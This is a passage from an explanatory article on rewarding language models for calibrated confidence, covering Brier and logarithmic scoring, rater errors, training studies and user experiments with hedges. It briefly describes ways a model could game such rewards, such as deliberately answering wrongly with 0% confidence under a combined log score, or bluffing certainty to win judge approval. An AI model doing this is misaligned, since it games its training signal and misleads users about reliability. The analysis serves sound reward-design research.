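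Stating 60% gives the lowest average penalty. In general, if claims are right with probability *p* and the model states confidence *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The model can't avoid the first term without learning more about the subject. The second term is the penalty for misstating its confidence, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

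The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could give a wrong answer such as "1850", state a confidence of 0%, and receive no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. A model that states its confidence honestly then earns *p*² on average, where *p* is the probability that its answer is right, so its best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right. If that probability is 60%, the model earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

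This reward still doesn't favor abstaining. If "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with an honestly stated confidence of 10% scores slightly higher, at 0.01. Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding such a guess may be preferable, particularly for users who disregard low-confidence warnings. A developer who agrees would have to give "I don't know" a positive reward. A reward of 0.25, for example, would make abstaining the better choice whenever the model was less than 50% sure.

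### When the content judgment is wrong

The Brier score is only as reliable as the verdicts it uses. If a rater wrongly marks "It was 1968" correct, a stated confidence of 95% receives a penalty of 0.0025, while an honest 40% receives 0.36. Over many ratings, the model learns to state the chance that raters will approve its claim, which can differ from the chance that the claim is true.

Occasional random mistakes by raters have a limited effect on the confidence a model learns to state. If raters misjudge one in ten right claims and one in ten wrong claims, they will approve 58% of claims that are right 60% of the time. The model then gets the lowest average penalty by stating 58% confidence.

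Rater mistakes do much more harm when they mostly favor the model. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught only about a fifth of the factually wrong baseline answers. If 60% of a model's claims were correct, raters who caught a fifth of the errors and approved every correct claim would approve 92% of all the claims. The average penalty would be 0.07 for stating 92% confidence and 0.18 for stating an honest 60%. The score would train the model to be overconfident, even though no rater had seen a confidence marker.

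AI judges can introduce the same problem. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes mark incorrect answers as correct, including long wrong answers to math problems. A developer can estimate how often a human or AI judge accepts wrong claims by mixing in questions with known answers and counting the errors the judge misses.

### Models trained to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained one copy to earn points only for correct answers and another to earn the same points minus the Brier score. The training questions came from HotpotQA and required facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. They repeated the comparison with models trained on math problems.

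The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence. They then averaged each group's gap between average confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A calibration error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

| Test questions | Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 |
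| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Math | None | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Math | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

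The correctness-only reward resembles masked ratings with no second score, because confidence has no effect on it. On HotpotQA, the model trained with this reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have if it always claimed certainty. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration was worse than before training. Adding the Brier score greatly reduced the error with little or no loss of accuracy, but the remaining error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large.

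The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence only lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic score instead. A model that states confidence *q* earns log(*q*) when it is right and log(1 − *q*) when it is wrong, so a confident error can be penalized far more heavily than under the Brier score. As Damani and colleagues warn, this makes the score risky to combine with a point for correctness. With natural logarithms, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would earn more from the combined reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* avoided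 this problem by having the model write its answer first, then training only the confidence that followed.

The main test used Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on trivia questions. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Without further training, the error on medical exam questions also fell, from 0.45 to 0.11. On questions about everyday knowledge, the error hardly changed (0.28 before and 0.29 after), though the stated confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This ability is worth measuring separately because a model that is right 63% of the time could get a calibration error of zero by giving 63% as its confidence in every answer.

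Both teams checked answers against answer keys. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the recorded answer, and Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA. Masked raters could judge answers where no key exists, but their mistakes would then affect the reward. The models were also small, with no more than 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and newer generations have since replaced them.

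The models stated their confidence as numbers, which are easier to score than hedges. If one reader takes "I think" to mean 50% and another takes it to mean 80%, the squared-error penalty for the same hedge on a correct claim is 0.25 under the first reading and 0.04 under the second.

Yeh and colleagues rewrite a model's answers instead of changing its training. They estimate how likely an answer is to be right, pick hedging phrases that convey about that much confidence from a list, and have a language model work them into the text. A developer could use a similar method to add suitable hedges to the answers of a model trained on masked ratings. However, language models rather than people judged how much confidence each phrase conveyed, so the developer should check the list with real readers.

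### Letting the judge see the markers

A developer could instead show the judge the original wording and ask whether its confidence matches its correctness. A person can interpret phrases that a program would score incorrectly, and recognize that "may" in a medical warning isn't a sign of doubt.

Asking the judge a simple yes-or-no question would reward bluffing. Suppose the judge approves confident answers that are right and hedged answers that are wrong. A model that is 60% sure would win approval 60% of the time by sounding certain and only 40% of the time by hedging. To maximize approval, it should sound certain whenever it is more than 50% sure. The developer can raise that threshold by penalizing confident errors more than unnecessary hedges. If the penalty for a confident error is three times as large, sounding certain is the better strategy only when the model is more than 75% sure.

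A rater's view of whether an answer is correct may also depend on how confident the answer sounds. A rater who believes "definitely 1968" because of the "definitely" would then praise its confidence as justified. The two-stage interface described earlier would prevent this by recording the rater's judgment of the content before revealing the wording.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that Leng and colleagues found that ordinary reward models, which are software judges, favor answers with high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues developed two training methods that reward answers whose confidence matches their correctness. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested these methods on trivia questions, the calibration errors were 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained model's 0.35. The comparison covers one task, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues were promoting a competing method. The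 result is only weak evidence about human judges, but it suggests that showing a judge the confidence doesn't guarantee calibration.

### What users do with hedges

The best reason to let raters see hedges is that users need them. A user who relies on a wrong medical answer may be harmed, a risk raters don't face when they approve a wrong answer.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how hedges affect users. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Some also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were right. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. The hedges were first-person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical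 model.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not statistically significant.

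The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to identify wrong answers. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges may have made them more careful with the AI in general, which was useful when half of its answers were wrong. With a system nearly always right, the same caution could lead people to reject good answers, a risk that *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also points to.

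The exact phrase also matters. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues on capital cities, 84% of people relied on a reply that began "I'm pretty confident it's", but only 52% relied on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's". Only 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". With 25 people per phrase, these figures are uncertain, but a model whose training ignores such differences could mislead users even if every fact it states is correct. Microsoft, citing Kim and colleagues, recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns developers to test them with users because they can backfire.

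Raters don't need to see the hedges for any of this. A developer can hide them during the content judgment, score the model's confidence separately, and still show them to users. Showing hedges to raters also wouldn't ensure that the model learned to use them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers than people who saw none, but were less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). If raters react the same way, rewarding the answers they prefer would discourage hedges that help users avoid mistakes.
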